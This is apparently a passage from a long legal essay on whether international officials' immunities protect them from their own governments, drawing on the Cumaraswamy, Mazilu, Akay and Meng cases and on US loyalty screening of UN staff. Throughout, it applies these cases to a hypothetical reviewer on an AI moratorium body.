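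All these treaties grant immunity for the organisation's benefit, not the individual's. Grabowska-Biernat calls this immunity strictly functional, in contrast to a diplomat's. This arrangement protects the official. If the immunity were Weller's own, her government could press her to renounce it, perhaps as proof that she had nothing to hide. She cannot renounce it because it belongs to the organisation.

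A reviewer cannot keep her immunity if the organisation decides to waive it. The UN Secretary-General may waive an official's or an expert's immunity, and must do so if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's own immunity. Because immunity can be waived, it need not put officials above the law. If a reviewer took a bribe, the organisation should waive her immunity so that a court can hear the case. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a waiver must always be express, so no government can infer one from the organisation's silence.

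The weak point in the MIRI agreement is that the Director-General decides whether to waive immunity. If the United States or China asked for a waiver to prosecute one of its own nationals, the Director-General would have a personal reason to agree, because either state can block a second term. The test for waiver is also loose, because it rests on the Director-General's opinion of what justice and the organisation require.

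A government may also deny that an act was official. Section 30 of the General Convention sends such disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Only states can be parties to cases there, so a UN body instead asks the court for an advisory opinion, which the UN and the state have agreed in advance to accept as decisive. Without that agreement, an advisory opinion is not binding. Romania refused to accept Section 30 when it joined the convention, so the UN requested the 1989 opinion under its general power to seek advice, and Romania had no duty to follow it. China also joined with a reservation to Section 30. A moratorium that depends on Chinese and American consent would need both governments to accept a court's answer, and neither is likely to do so readily.

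### The Cumaraswamy case

The UN first used Section 30 against a state over an interview in a trade magazine. In 1994 Param Cumaraswamy, a senior Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an unpaid, part-time post. In November 1995 the British magazine *International Commercial Litigation* published an article on Malaysia's courts that quoted him. He said one case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", but added that he had not finished investigating it.

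Two companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur in December 1996, and three more suits followed in 1997. The plaintiffs claimed a total of 280 million ringgit, or about $112 million, according to the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999). They were businesspeople, companies and a lawyer, so the Malaysian government was not openly attacking him. But it could have helped him by telling its courts what the UN had found, and it did not.

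In March 1997 the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken as rapporteur and was therefore immune. Five days later Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate that left out Annan's finding and stated that the immunity covered "only" words spoken in the course of the mission. This in effect left the judge to decide whether Cumaraswamy's words met that test. The UN's lawyers had seen a draft and objected, but the minister refused to change it. The judge treated Annan's note as an opinion of little value as evidence, ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs at once and gave him fourteen days to file a defence. In February 1998 Malaysia's highest court refused to hear his appeal, describing him as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". By August, although no court had settled whether his opponents could sue him, they were claiming 860,000 ringgit (about $215,000)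 from him in legal costs.

The Malaysian judges had a serious argument. If the Secretary-General's word settles the matter, the UN decides whether its own agents can be sued, and people who believe an agent has defamed them never get a hearing. The UN wanted the Court to rule that the Secretary-General had exclusive authority over the question, subject only to the Court itself. Malaysia denied that he had this authority.

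The International Court of Justice avoided that dispute because the UN's Economic and Social Council had asked it a differently worded question. In its opinion of 29 April 1999, it found by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. It also set out how a national court should treat a finding of immunity by the Secretary-General. The government must pass the finding to the national court immediately. The finding creates a presumption of immunity, which the judge may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The judge must decide on immunity before hearing anything else, because immunity loses most of its benefit if the official must first sit through a trial.

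Malaysia had failed on both the notice and the timing. The Court held the state responsible for its judges' conduct, and their independence from the government was no defence. All fifteen judges agreed that Cumaraswamy should not bear any costs the Malaysian courts had imposed on him. For people harmed by a UN agent, the Court pointed to Section 29 of the General Convention, which obliges the UN to provide some other way of settling their claims. The value of that obligation to them depends on whether the UN meets it.

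Suppose prosecutors at home charge Weller with showing secret training code to a colleague from the rival state, and the Director-General certifies that the two were reviewing an application together. If her treaty followed the Court's approach, the judge would have to start from that certificate and rule on it before hearing any evidence about the code. But the Court gave no example of a most compelling reason, and a prosecutor would certainly offer national security as one.

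### What happened to the lawsuits

The opinion did not end the suits. The Malaysian government passed it on to the courts, as the Court had told it to. But in October 1999 a High Court registrar held that the opinion did not bind his court and let the fourth suit continue, as Malaysiakini's *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed* reported. Cumaraswamy appealed, and Judge R.K. Nathan struck out that suit on 7 July 2000.

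Nathan gave narrow reasons in the High Court of Malaysia's *MBf Capital Bhd v Cumaraswamy* (2000). He held that the opinion prevailed because Malaysia's government had agreed to accept it. He thought the international judges should have sent the question of immunity back to Malaysia's courts, and he said his ruling would not be a precedent for every future case. He also made each side pay its own costs. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000) called his reasoning on costs partisan. Nathan may have kept to the letter of the opinion, since a person's own legal fees are arguably not costs that a court has imposed, but Cumaraswamy still had to pay to defend a case that should never have gone to court.

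The other three suits continued for almost another year. In March 2001 a different judge hinted that he did not feel bound by the opinion either, according to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*. The plaintiffs withdrew in May and June 2001, four and a half years after the first writ and more than two years after the Court's opinion. Cumaraswamy kept his post and never paid damages, so the immunity did eventually protect him. But a reviewer on a three-year term could spend her whole term waiting for the same result, and her colleagues would see what happened to her.

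### What immunity does not reach

A government can respect every immunity and still hurt an official without going to court. Malaysia tried this while the suits were pending. In early 2000 its ambassador argued at the UN for a limit on rapporteurs' terms that would have ended Cumaraswamy's that April. He also departed from his prepared text to complain about rapporteurs who comment on their own countries, according to an activist quoted in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks to limit UN special rapporteur's term*. The attempt failed, and the International Commission of Jurists' *Malaysia* (2002) records that Cumaraswamy got three more years. Immunity would not have helped him if the attempt had succeeded, because arguing against a reappointment is not legal process.

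Immunities don't protect a career at home either. A ministry could leave Weller off a shortlist in five years' time without arresting, suing or taxing her. In 1946 the UN's founders drafted a separate resolution asking for arrangements to protect the pension rights of officials who moved to the UN from national service. They did not put this into the General Convention, so governments that join the treaty do not promise it. Sections 18, 19 and 22 of the Convention do not mention citizenship. A UN travel document may let an official cross a border without a passport, but it doesn't make her a citizen of any country, and she will need a country to live in when her term ends.

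Immunity protects an official's reputation even less. It stops people from suing her over her words, but it does not stop a minister from calling her a traitor on television. If she responds, she may break her duty of discretion. In 1989 Romania told the UN that Mazilu, its own national, no longer had the intellectual capacity to write an unbiased report, and nothing in the General Convention prevented Romania from saying so.

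Relatives outside the household have the least protection. If Weller were a senior official, her husband would share her immunities. If she were an ordinary official, he could go abroad with her free of immigration restrictions but could still be sued or arrested. Her parents would have no protection unless they depended on her for support, and a brother with a business and a government licence to renew would have none in any case.

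## Do immunities protect an official from their own government?

Joan Weller's own government has the most to gain from her vote, and her family lives in the country it controls. The immunities in the General Convention would do little for her if they didn't apply in that country. Diplomatic immunity protects an ambassador from arrest in the country that receives her, but her own state can arrest her as soon as she gets home.

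Two international courts have considered whether the immunity of people who work for the UN also holds against their own governments. Both concluded that it does, one more cautiously than the other. In each case, the government had been ignoring the immunity for years when the court ruled.

### Mazilu's report on young people

In 1984 Romania nominated Dumitru Mazilu, one of its officials, for a UN sub-commission of independent experts on discrimination and minorities, and he was elected. In August 1985 the sub-commission asked him to report on the human rights of young people, especially their rights to life, education and work. Romania was then a communist dictatorship under Nicolae Ceaușescu, so an honest report was likely to embarrass it.

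Mazilu never got to Geneva to present the report while Ceaușescu ruled. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989) sets out the different reasons he and his government gave. Romania told the UN in August 1987 that he had suffered a heart attack, and later that he had applied for disability retirement. Mazilu confirmed that he had been in hospital twice, but wrote that he was willing to travel and that the authorities were refusing him a permit. He also wrote that they had forced him out of his government posts in December 1987. Two months later, by his account, a special commission from the foreign ministry asked him to give up the report voluntarily, and he refused.

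Contact between Mazilu and the UN was almost impossible. Officials in Geneva regularly sent him material for the report, but he wrote back that he had not received it. In August 1988 they cabled him an invitation, but the telegrams did not reach him, and the UN's information centre in Bucharest could not find him. A personal intermediary then brought the sub-commission's chairman a letter in which Mazilu wrote that he could come at any time, that he lacked only his government's approval, and that the authorities should end the "police terror against my family". The *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (Sofaer, Rashkow and Balton, 1989) quoted the letter to the Court. Romania told the UN that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and refused to let anyone visit Mazilu.

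Romania also tried to replace Mazilu. When his term on the sub-commission ended, it nominated Ion Diaconu, who soon offered his own report on the same subject. The UN secretariat refused to circulate it because only the sub-commission or a higher body could reassign the work. If the secretariat had accepted it, Romania would have got an author it preferred without arresting or suing anyone. Weller's government could try something similar by letting her term lapse and nominating a successor to take over her files. She would be safer if she kept her unfinished cases until she had decided them.

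### Romania's arguments and the Court's answer

In January 1989 Romania argued that rapporteurs are not experts on mission, because they work only occasionally. It added that even if they were, their immunities would begin only when they left on a journey for the UN, and would mainly cover the countries they visited or crossed. In their own country, they would be immune only for what they said or wrote for the mission.

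On this reading, Romania could prevent most of Mazilu's immunities from beginning by denying him the travel permit he needed to start a journey. The argument had some basis, because diplomatic law gives envoys no immunity from their own state and the word "mission" originally meant sending someone somewhere.

The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court for an opinion in May 1989, by 24 votes to 8 with 19 abstentions. On 15 December the judges unanimously rejected Romania's reading. They accepted the history of the word "mission", but found that it now means any task entrusted to a person, with or without travel. Section 22 is meant to keep experts independent, and an expert who works at home needs that independence too.

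To decide whether nationality mattered, the judges compared the groups the General Convention covers. Section 15 denies state delegates immunity against their own government, but the articles on officials and experts contain no such exception. Several states, including Turkey and the United States, had also entered reservations limiting certain immunities for their own nationals or residents, which would have been unnecessary if the Convention gave such people no protection at home. Romania had entered no such reservation, so Mazilu could invoke Section 22 against it.

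By the same reasoning, a state that makes a valid reservation to Section 22 can deny these protections to its own nationals. If a moratorium treaty allowed such reservations, the leading AI states could withhold protection from the reviewers they can most easily pressure.

The unanimous opinion was also narrow. The Council had asked only whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu, so the judges did not decide whether Romania had broken it. Section 22 does not mention a right to leave one's country. Sofaer and colleagues, writing for the American government, argued that Romania was in effect detaining Mazilu inside its borders by refusing the permit, and that it was violating his right to communicate with the UN.

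But Sofaer and colleagues conceded that a state could imprison an expert it had convicted of a serious, non-political crime unrelated to the mission. It would have to let him do as much of his UN work as the circumstances reasonably allowed. A government that wanted to silence a reviewer would look for a charge of that kind.

Romania's reservation to Section 30 mattered more in practice, because it left the government free to ignore the opinion. Romania also argued that the Court could not give an opinion without its consent. The judges disagreed, because an advisory opinion guides the UN body that requests it and does not need any state's consent. They did not decide whether a request under Section 30 would have failed.

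### What freed Mazilu

Mazilu finished his report without the Court's help. He sent it to Geneva in instalments, through channels the judges did not describe, and the sub-commission circulated it in July 1989, five months before the Court's opinion. He could do this because his task was to write a report, but a reviewer who has to examine training code at a guarded site and then vote could hardly do that by sending out documents.

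The revolution, rather than the court's opinion, freed Mazilu. Protests against Ceaușescu began in Timișoara on 16 December, the day after the opinion, and he fled Bucharest on 22 December. Mazilu emerged from confinement and became a leading member of the National Salvation Front, which took power. The old government had resisted the UN's requests for almost two years and fell a week after the opinion, so nobody can know whether longer pressure would have changed its mind.

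### A UN judge arrested at home

Aydın Sefa Akay, a retired Turkish ambassador, had stronger protection than Mazilu. He was a judge of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), the UN court that finishes the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its statute gives the judges a diplomat's immunities while they are "engaged on the business of the Mechanism". The statute also has them work remotely where possible, to save money.

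In July 2016 the tribunal's president, Theodor Meron, assigned Akay to a five-judge bench to consider whether to reopen the case of Augustin Ngirabatware, a former Rwandan minister serving a sentence for his part in the 1994 genocide. Akay worked on the case from Turkey.

Ten days before this assignment, part of the Turkish army had attempted a coup. On 21 September police arrested Akay at his home in Istanbul and took his computers, his phones and two books. Prosecutors accused him of belonging to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which Turkey blamed for the coup. Their evidence was the two books, one of them by Gülen, and his use of ByLock, a messaging app that they believed only Gülen's followers used. Akay replied that he had used the app to talk about Freemasonry with friends in Burkina Faso, and that he owned more than 2,000 books.

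In October the UN's lawyers formally asserted Akay's immunity and asked Turkey to release him. In January 2017 Meron ordered Turkey to end the case and free him by 14 February. A Security Council resolution obliges all states to comply with the tribunal's orders, and Turkey had voted for the tribunal's statute as a member of the Council. The day after Meron's order, the Turkish justice minister said on television that Akay had no diplomatic immunity and would stay in prison, according to *The Immunity of Judge Akay in Turkey*, a 2018 note from the American Society of International Law.

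Meanwhile the Ngirabatware case had stopped. JusticeInfo's *Turkey jails a UN judge* reports that at a hearing in January, the tribunal's own prosecutors proposed replacing Akay with another judge and moving him to a different case, which they thought would preserve his immunity. Meron chose to confront Turkey instead. If an AI board replaced an arrested reviewer in this way, the arrest would have changed who decided the application, though the board would be tempted to do it if companies were waiting for its decisions.

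In June 2017 an Ankara court convicted Akay, an international judge, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation and sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. It released him while he appealed, but he forfeited his passport, according to IRMCT's *Statement of the Mechanism on Conviction of Judge Aydin Sefa Akay*. He then resumed work on the Ngirabatware case from Turkey, where for about a year the government could have sent him back to prison while he was deciding the case.

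The UN Secretary-General ended this arrangement in June 2018, when he renewed the terms of 23 of the 24 judges who wanted to continue, according to IRMCT's *UN Secretary-General re-appoints Judge Theodor Meron as President of the Mechanism*. He did not renew Akay's. Turkey had called for Akay's removal, and Meron described the decision as a "dangerous precedent", according to Detektor's *Hague Judge Loses Job After Turkish Terrorism Conviction* (2018).

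Christoph Flügge, a German judge of the same tribunal, resigned the following January. According to GPIL, a University of Bonn record of German practice in international law, he cited personal reasons and his concern for judicial independence. In February 2021 Turkey's Court of Cassation upheld Akay's conviction, and Akay went back to prison.

### The European Court's judgment

Akay complained to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2016, and its judges ruled in April 2024 in *Case of Aydin Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024). They considered whether Turkey had detained him by a lawful procedure, as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. For this purpose the law includes international law, although the judges had no power to decide on a UN immunity as such.

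The Turkish courts had rejected Akay's immunity for different reasons. The trial court gave him only the functional immunity of an ordinary UN official, which did not cover a terrorism charge. The appeal court accepted that he had a diplomat's immunities, but applied the rule for national delegates, who have none against their own state. The Constitutional Court added that diplomats have no immunity from the state that sends them. Turkey's government warned that if Akay were right, UN judges could commit murder at home and be tried only if the UN agreed. Akay answered that if his immunity covered only his work as a judge, a government could arrest him while he was out shopping.

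All seven European judges found for Akay, including Saadet Yüksel, the judge elected for Turkey. The tribunal's statute uses the same words as Section 19 of the General Convention, which covers the UN's most senior officials. Akay therefore appeared to have had full diplomatic immunity until his term ended in June 2018, even while working at home. The judges saw strong reasons to hold that an international judge does not represent a state, so the exceptions for delegates and diplomats did not apply to him.

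They concluded that the detention was unlawful because nobody could have foreseen the Turkish courts' interpretation. The courts' delay in considering his immunity was also unlawful. The Cumaraswamy opinion requires judges to settle such questions at the outset, but the Turkish courts first examined his immunity in any detail on the day they convicted him, almost nine months after his arrest.

The judgment also helps anyone who reviews confidential files at home. Because Akay worked from his house, the judges gave it the heightened protection of an office and found the search unlawful. Turkey could not rely on the state of emergency it had declared after the coup, because the European Convention lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency only in ways that respect its other international obligations. A government that arrested an AI reviewer would probably invoke national security, and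 this part of the judgment would count against it.

The European Court of Human Rights awarded Akay 28,100 euros in damages and costs but declined to order his release, because its findings concerned his detention before trial and he was by then serving a sentence. It left Turkey to choose how to repair the violation. Two of the seven judges wrote separately that reparation should put Akay in the position he would have been in without the violations, and that immunity must not become "an empty shell".

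A commentary on the judgment, *On an International Judge's Immunity* (EJIL: Talk!), objected that Turkey had benefited from its own wrong. Akay seems to have lost his post because Turkey arrested and convicted him, and without the post he had no personal immunity from prison. The objection is persuasive, although the judges did not give the loss of his post as their reason for refusing to release him.

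When the judgment became final in September 2024, Akay was still in prison. Turkey had already refused to carry out other judgments of the same court, as Human Rights Watch documents in *Defiance of European Court Judgments and Erosion of Judicial Independence* (2025), so it had reason to think it could delay. An American or Chinese reviewer would be in an even weaker position, because neither the United States nor China has joined the European Convention.

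### How far the Akay case reaches

Niv (2025), a lawyer who used to work at Akay's tribunal, points out in *The Immunity of International Judges in Their Home Countries* that Akay's arrest had nothing to do with his judging. Nobody suspected Turkey of trying to influence the Ngirabatware case, and it also detained 160 senior Turkish judges after the coup. Akay's case is therefore weak evidence that governments use arrest to control international decisions.

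Akay's arrest is better evidence of how an arrest affects an international body, whatever the motive. The bench lost a member and the case stalled for months. A government that did want to remove a reviewer would also choose a charge unrelated to her work, and outsiders would struggle to tell that arrest from one made for other reasons. Functional immunity would not protect her against such a charge. Personal immunity would, without anyone having to prove the government's motive, but Akay had personal immunity and still went to prison.

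Niv also cautions that most treaties give international judges less protection at home than Akay had. Dutch judges of the International Court of Justice have only functional immunity in the Netherlands, where the Court sits. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a similar arrangement with Germany for German judges. Judges of the International Criminal Court are safe from arrest in their own country only as far as their independent work requires. Akay's tribunal was unusual because it expected its judges to work from their home countries. Niv therefore doubts that the judgment supports a general rule. If the drafters of an AI treaty want reviewers to have personal immunity in their own countries, they should write it into the text rather than leave a court to infer it.

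Niv also thinks the accusations against Akay, made soon after a coup attempt, might have been serious enough to override the UN's claim of immunity if the Turkish courts had considered it at the start. The European judges did not rule this out. A better-advised government could avoid Turkey's mistake by having its courts promptly examine the immunity before setting it aside.

Waiving immunity is a simpler answer to the fear that judges could commit crimes with impunity. After such a waiver, British courts convicted Lydia Mugambe, another judge of Akay's tribunal, of modern slavery offences.

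### Interpol's president and the UN's staff in Yemen

Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, when his own government put him under investigation in 2018. The presidency is a part-time post, and he was also a vice-minister of public security in China. In September he flew to China from France, where Interpol has its headquarters, and disappeared. On 7 October China announced that its anti-corruption agency was investigating him. Interpol received his resignation the same day and accepted it. In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes worth about $2 million. His wife, who obtained asylum in France, called the case political.

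Meng had much less legal protection than Akay. Interpol is not part of the UN, so the General Convention did not cover him, and Interpol's headquarters agreement binds France but not China. Interpol asked China for clarification but did not publicly claim that he was immune. China accused him of crimes in his Chinese government jobs, which functional immunity would not have covered anyway. His arrest shows how exposed officials are if they keep a government job alongside an international one, as reviewers on secondment would. It also suggests an easy safeguard, which is to treat a resignation as void if the official may have written it in custody.

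The Yemeni UN staff detained by the Houthis have immunity only for official acts, so it matters who decides which acts are official. The Houthis have accused UN staff of spying, and captors who call the work itself espionage can deny that the immunity applies. The Houthis also did not sign the General Convention, and the Taliban, who have also detained Afghan members of a UN mission, were not the government that joined it.

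All these cases became known because something had gone wrong. If a foreign ministry's lawyer persuades a prosecutor not to charge a UN official, nothing will appear in court records or newspapers, so these cases are no guide to how often immunity works against an official's own government. They do suggest that when a government is determined to hold one of its own citizens, a valid immunity will not get that person released quickly.

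| Case | Did the law recognise the immunity? | Did the home authorities obey it? | How long did relief take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazilu, Romania | Yes. The International Court of Justice held in 1989 that Section 22 applied to him at home | No | About three and a half years from the first travel refusal he reported, and it came through a revolution |
| Akay, Turkey | Yes, according to the UN in 2016. The European Court found in 2024 that he appeared to have full diplomatic immunity | No | Almost nine months until provisional release; more than seven and a half years until the European judgment, which did not free him |
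| Meng, China | No clear immunity in China, and Interpol did not publicly claim any | The issue did not arise | No relief; he received a sentence of thirteen and a half years |
| UN staff held by the Houthis, Yemen | Yes, for official acts, according to the UN | No | No relief for the 73 people still in detention in June 2026, some of them after two years |

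## What happened when the United States screened Americans working at the United Nations?

The United States dealt with the Americans on the UN's staff mainly through the UN itself, whereas Romania and Turkey put pressure on their citizens at home, where the UN could not reach them. In 1952, US investigations led the Secretary-General to dismiss some of these Americans. From 1953, the United States investigated every American the UN employed or wanted to employ and reported its findings to the Secretary-General. The screening continued until 1986 and is probably the longest test of Article 100 by a democracy.

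### The inquiries of 1952

In 1945 the United States wanted the Secretary-General to choose staff freely, and for several years it neither recommended Americans for UN jobs nor vetted them. By the autumn of 1949 the State Department had begun to worry about communists in the UN secretariat. It secretly arranged with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to send him adverse comments on particular Americans. The comments were very short because the evidence was classified. *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953), a secret message to 62 American posts abroad, described the arrangement. The editors who later published the message found no record of the arrangement in the department's files.

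Lie believed at the time that he had no power to dismiss anyone for being a communist. When he did let such people go, he had to rely on some other ground in the staff rules.

In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York, a panel of citizens that decides in private whether to bring criminal charges, started investigating Americans at the UN. Two congressional subcommittees did the same. They asked employees whether they had spied or had ever belonged to the Communist Party. Several refused to answer, relying on the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. The grand jury criticised the UN and the State Department but charged nobody. A second grand jury took over in January 1953 and had charged nobody by that November.

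### Lie dismisses the Americans who would not answer

Alexander Svenchansky, an information officer in the UN's radio division, had held a permanent contract since 1947. On 14 October 1952 he refused to tell a Senate subcommittee whether he was a member of the Communist Party. Eight days later Lie put him on special leave, and the personnel director then asked him to stay out of the building, according to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 30*.

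Lie meanwhile asked three lawyers what he should do. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1952) names them as William Mitchell, a former American attorney general, Edwin Herbert of Britain and the Belgian professor P. Veldekens. This Commission of Jurists advised that anyone who invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked about spying, subversion or party membership was unsuitable for UN employment in the United States. The staff regulations did not clearly allow Lie to dismiss people for this, so the jurists argued that he had an "inherent right" to end a contract after a fundamental breach. They also urged all member states to respect his sole responsibility for choosing staff.

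On 1 December Lie sent Svenchansky the jurists' opinion and told him to answer the subcommittee's questions or lose his job. Svenchansky replied that surrendering a constitutional right would go against the spirit of the Charter. Lie dismissed him on 5 December, less than eight weeks after the hearing, although nobody had criticised his work.

At least 21 Americans lost their UN jobs in this way or in related terminations, which is the number who appealed. Lie had taken legal advice and made the final decisions himself, so he could say that no government had instructed him. But he had made UN officials' jobs depend on how they answered a national legislature.

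### How the executive order worked

On 9 January 1953, in his last days in office, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which turned the screening into a permanent system. The original text, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), used the loyalty boards that already judged federal employees. President Dwight Eisenhower replaced them in June with a single board for international staff. The procedure then had six steps:

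1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of every American he employed or was considering.
2. The Civil Service Commission, which managed federal personnel, searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and congressional committees. Unless the job was for ninety days or less, it also checked local police files and asked schools and former employers.
3. The FBI carried out a full field investigation if any derogatory information turned up. It investigated Americans in the internationally recruited staff in every case, unless their employment was for ninety days or less.
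4. If the FBI's report contained derogatory information, the board gave the person a written summary and the chance of a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to question opposing witnesses. The board could withhold secret evidence and still rely on it.
5. The board decided whether there was "reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the American government. The Secretary of State sent its opinion to the Secretary-General.
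6. The Secretary-General decided whether to hire, keep or dismiss the person.

The government could also send derogatory information to the Secretary-General before any hearing. The board could consider espionage and sabotage, but also "sympathetic association" with any group that the attorney general had listed as communist or subversive. A 1975 amendment narrowed that last criterion.

In October 1953 about 1,600 of the 3,356 staff at UN headquarters were American, according to figures the United Nations (1953) gave the General Assembly. The order also allowed similar arrangements with other international organisations.

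### The case for screening, and its weak point

The American government had a reasonable argument for screening. No employer wants to hire spies, the Charter requires staff of the highest integrity, and the FBI could find out things about Americans that the UN could not. Two of the three jurists who supported an exchange of information came from other countries. The order left the final decision to the Secretary-General and offered accused staff a hearing, which the staff Lie had already dismissed did not get.

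In March 1953 Lie offered to consider re-employing the dismissed staff if the American screening and his own advisory panel cleared them, and gave them four days to reply. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Personnel Policy* (1953) records that their lawyers refused because they thought the conditions violated the Charter and their clients' permanent contracts.

The screening's weak point was that the board had to judge officials' loyalty to the United States. That is a political judgement, and UN officials promise to serve only the UN in their work. Evidence of spying, by contrast, concerns a crime, and the UN can examine it for itself. The State Department knew that Lie would apply a different test from the board's. Matthews explained that Lie would ask whether someone was likely to engage in subversion, and that this somewhat different question would help convince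 other states that his independence was safe. The department still hoped that its information would lead him to the same conclusion.

The risk of losing American funding made the findings harder to ignore. The message warned that if the Assembly blocked the plan, Congress would almost certainly withhold funds from the UN or make it illegal for Americans to work there without clearance. India, Canada, France and several other states had reservations about the jurists' advice. The State Department expected most governments to accept it only if convinced that American support for the UN depended on it. The Secretary-General had to decide with that threat in mind, whatever the order said about his freedom to decide. A Director-General of an AI body funded by two powerful states could face the same threat from either of them.

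By November 1953 the loyalty board had not sent the UN any opinion, although the American government had reported some criminal convictions and other allegations to the UN. A few other governments had also sent derogatory information about their own nationals.

### Compensation without a return to work

Twenty-one dismissed Americans took their cases to the UN's administrative tribunal, which decided them on 21 August 1953. Their contracts largely determined the results.

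| Type of appointment and dismissal | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment ended | 10 | The tribunal upheld nine dismissals and overturned one |
| Permanent appointment ended | 10 | The tribunal overturned all ten |
| Permanent appointment, dismissed without notice for serious misconduct | 1 | The tribunal sent the case back to an internal appeals board |

The Secretary-General had wide discretion over temporary appointments, so temporary staff had to show that he had misused it. Only one succeeded, because party membership alone was not a valid reason for dismissal. The UN could dismiss permanent staff only on grounds listed in the staff regulations. In Svenchansky's case it relied on two, unsatisfactory services and serious misconduct.

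The tribunal rejected both. It held that "services" meant a person's work for the UN, which did not include answers to a Senate subcommittee. The Secretary-General could dismiss someone for serious misconduct without a disciplinary hearing only if the misconduct was obvious. Lie had needed advice from three lawyers, and he had then paid Svenchansky a termination indemnity, which the rules forbade in cases of serious misconduct.

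Svenchansky had also argued that the Senate's pressure and the UN's agreement with the State Department violated Article 100. The UN answered that Lie had only received information and had never given up his power to decide. The tribunal said it had no authority to judge the agreement under the Charter, however much the agreement had influenced the dismissal. Svenchansky won because Lie had broken the staff regulations, and the tribunal did not decide whether the United States had broken its promise.

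The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven winners, including Svenchansky. Its statute let the Secretary-General refuse, and Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that spring, refused all four. The tribunal awarded them compensation instead. The eleven awards ranged from $4,730, for the winner with a temporary appointment, to $40,000, and totaled $170,730. Each winner also received back pay, less what the UN had already paid on dismissal, and $300 for legal costs.

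Their success also brought them new scrutiny from the Senate subcommittee when it resumed its inquiry in September 1953. Its chairman wanted to know why Americans who had refused to discuss evidence of communist membership could receive "large money indemnities".

Hammarskjöld later became known for defending the independence of officials, but his actions here fit poorly with that reputation. He refused to reinstate the four, and that November he asked the Assembly for wider powers to end permanent appointments and to ban staff from all political activity he had not authorised, except voting. He insisted that he was not adjusting the rules to suit any country. There were respectable reasons for keeping UN officials out of party politics, but he made the request soon after a tribunal had ruled that his predecessor had exceeded his powers over staff.

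### The General Assembly has to pay

The UN needed $179,420 to pay the eleven, according to the case file of the International Court of Justice (1953). The United States objected. In December 1953 the Assembly asked the Court whether it could refuse to pay, and in July 1954 the Court held that the Assembly had no right to refuse on any grounds. *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* explains that the tribunal was an independent court whose judgments were final. The Assembly had created the tribunal and controlled the budget, but the judgments still bound it because it was part of the UN, which had lost the cases.

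The judges divided nine to three. According to a 1954 press report in Papers Past, the United States and Greece had argued that the Assembly could block the awards, while three American allies, France, Britain and the Netherlands, had argued that it could not. Without the Court's opinion, any government with enough support in the Assembly could have cancelled an award that an official had won. An AI body's founding treaty would need to prevent member states from blocking awards, because the states that pay its budget would also be the ones its reviewers had offended.

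### The UNESCO cases

The loyalty board also investigated Americans at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation in Paris. Several lost their posts, including Duberg, Leff, Wilcox and Bernstein, whose cases later reached the International Court of Justice. A British member of parliament told the House of Commons that UNESCO's Director-General had dismissed officials for refusing to appear before the board (Hansard, 1955).

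Duberg had a fixed-term contract, which would normally have left him in a weak position when it expired. But the Director-General had announced that staff whose contracts were about to end would be offered renewals if they met the required standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. He refused to renew Duberg's contract, even though UNESCO's appeals board disagreed. In February 1955 Duberg complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also heard UNESCO's staff disputes. He won in April, as did Leff and Wilcox. Bernstein won in October.

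UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction before the International Court of Justice. According to the Court's summary, the Board asked, among other questions, whether the tribunal could rule on how far the Director-General should help a member state carry out its policies. So the ILO tribunal had gone further into the relationship between an organisation and a government than the UN's tribunal had been willing to. In October 1956 the Court held that the ILO tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases, and the tribunal's judgments stood.

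The heads of the UN and UNESCO both acted against American staff before any tribunal had ruled on whether they could. Both heads depended on member states for money and cooperation, while the tribunals did not have to keep any government's goodwill. Joan Weller's government might likewise find it easier to persuade her Director-General to drop her than to persuade Weller to change her mind.

### Screening at the hiring stage

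After 1953 the screening mostly affected hiring, where it was hard to see. By 1963 only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds under the order, according to testimony to a House of Representatives committee. But the witness added that when organisations were choosing whom to hire, "in many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason". The UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete.

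People may also have stayed away from UN jobs to avoid the investigation. The loyalty programme for federal employees had a similar effect. Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, found that dismissals were surprisingly rare, but that many civil servants resigned rather than answer questions about their beliefs. A count of dismissed AI reviewers would likewise miss candidates an organisation never appointed because their government objected.

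### How American courts ended the screening

David Ozonoff, an American doctor and expert on international health, went through a full FBI investigation in 1970 to get a six-month job at the World Health Organization (WHO). The government cleared him after several months. When he applied again, WHO would not consider him until he had been through another investigation, so he sued.

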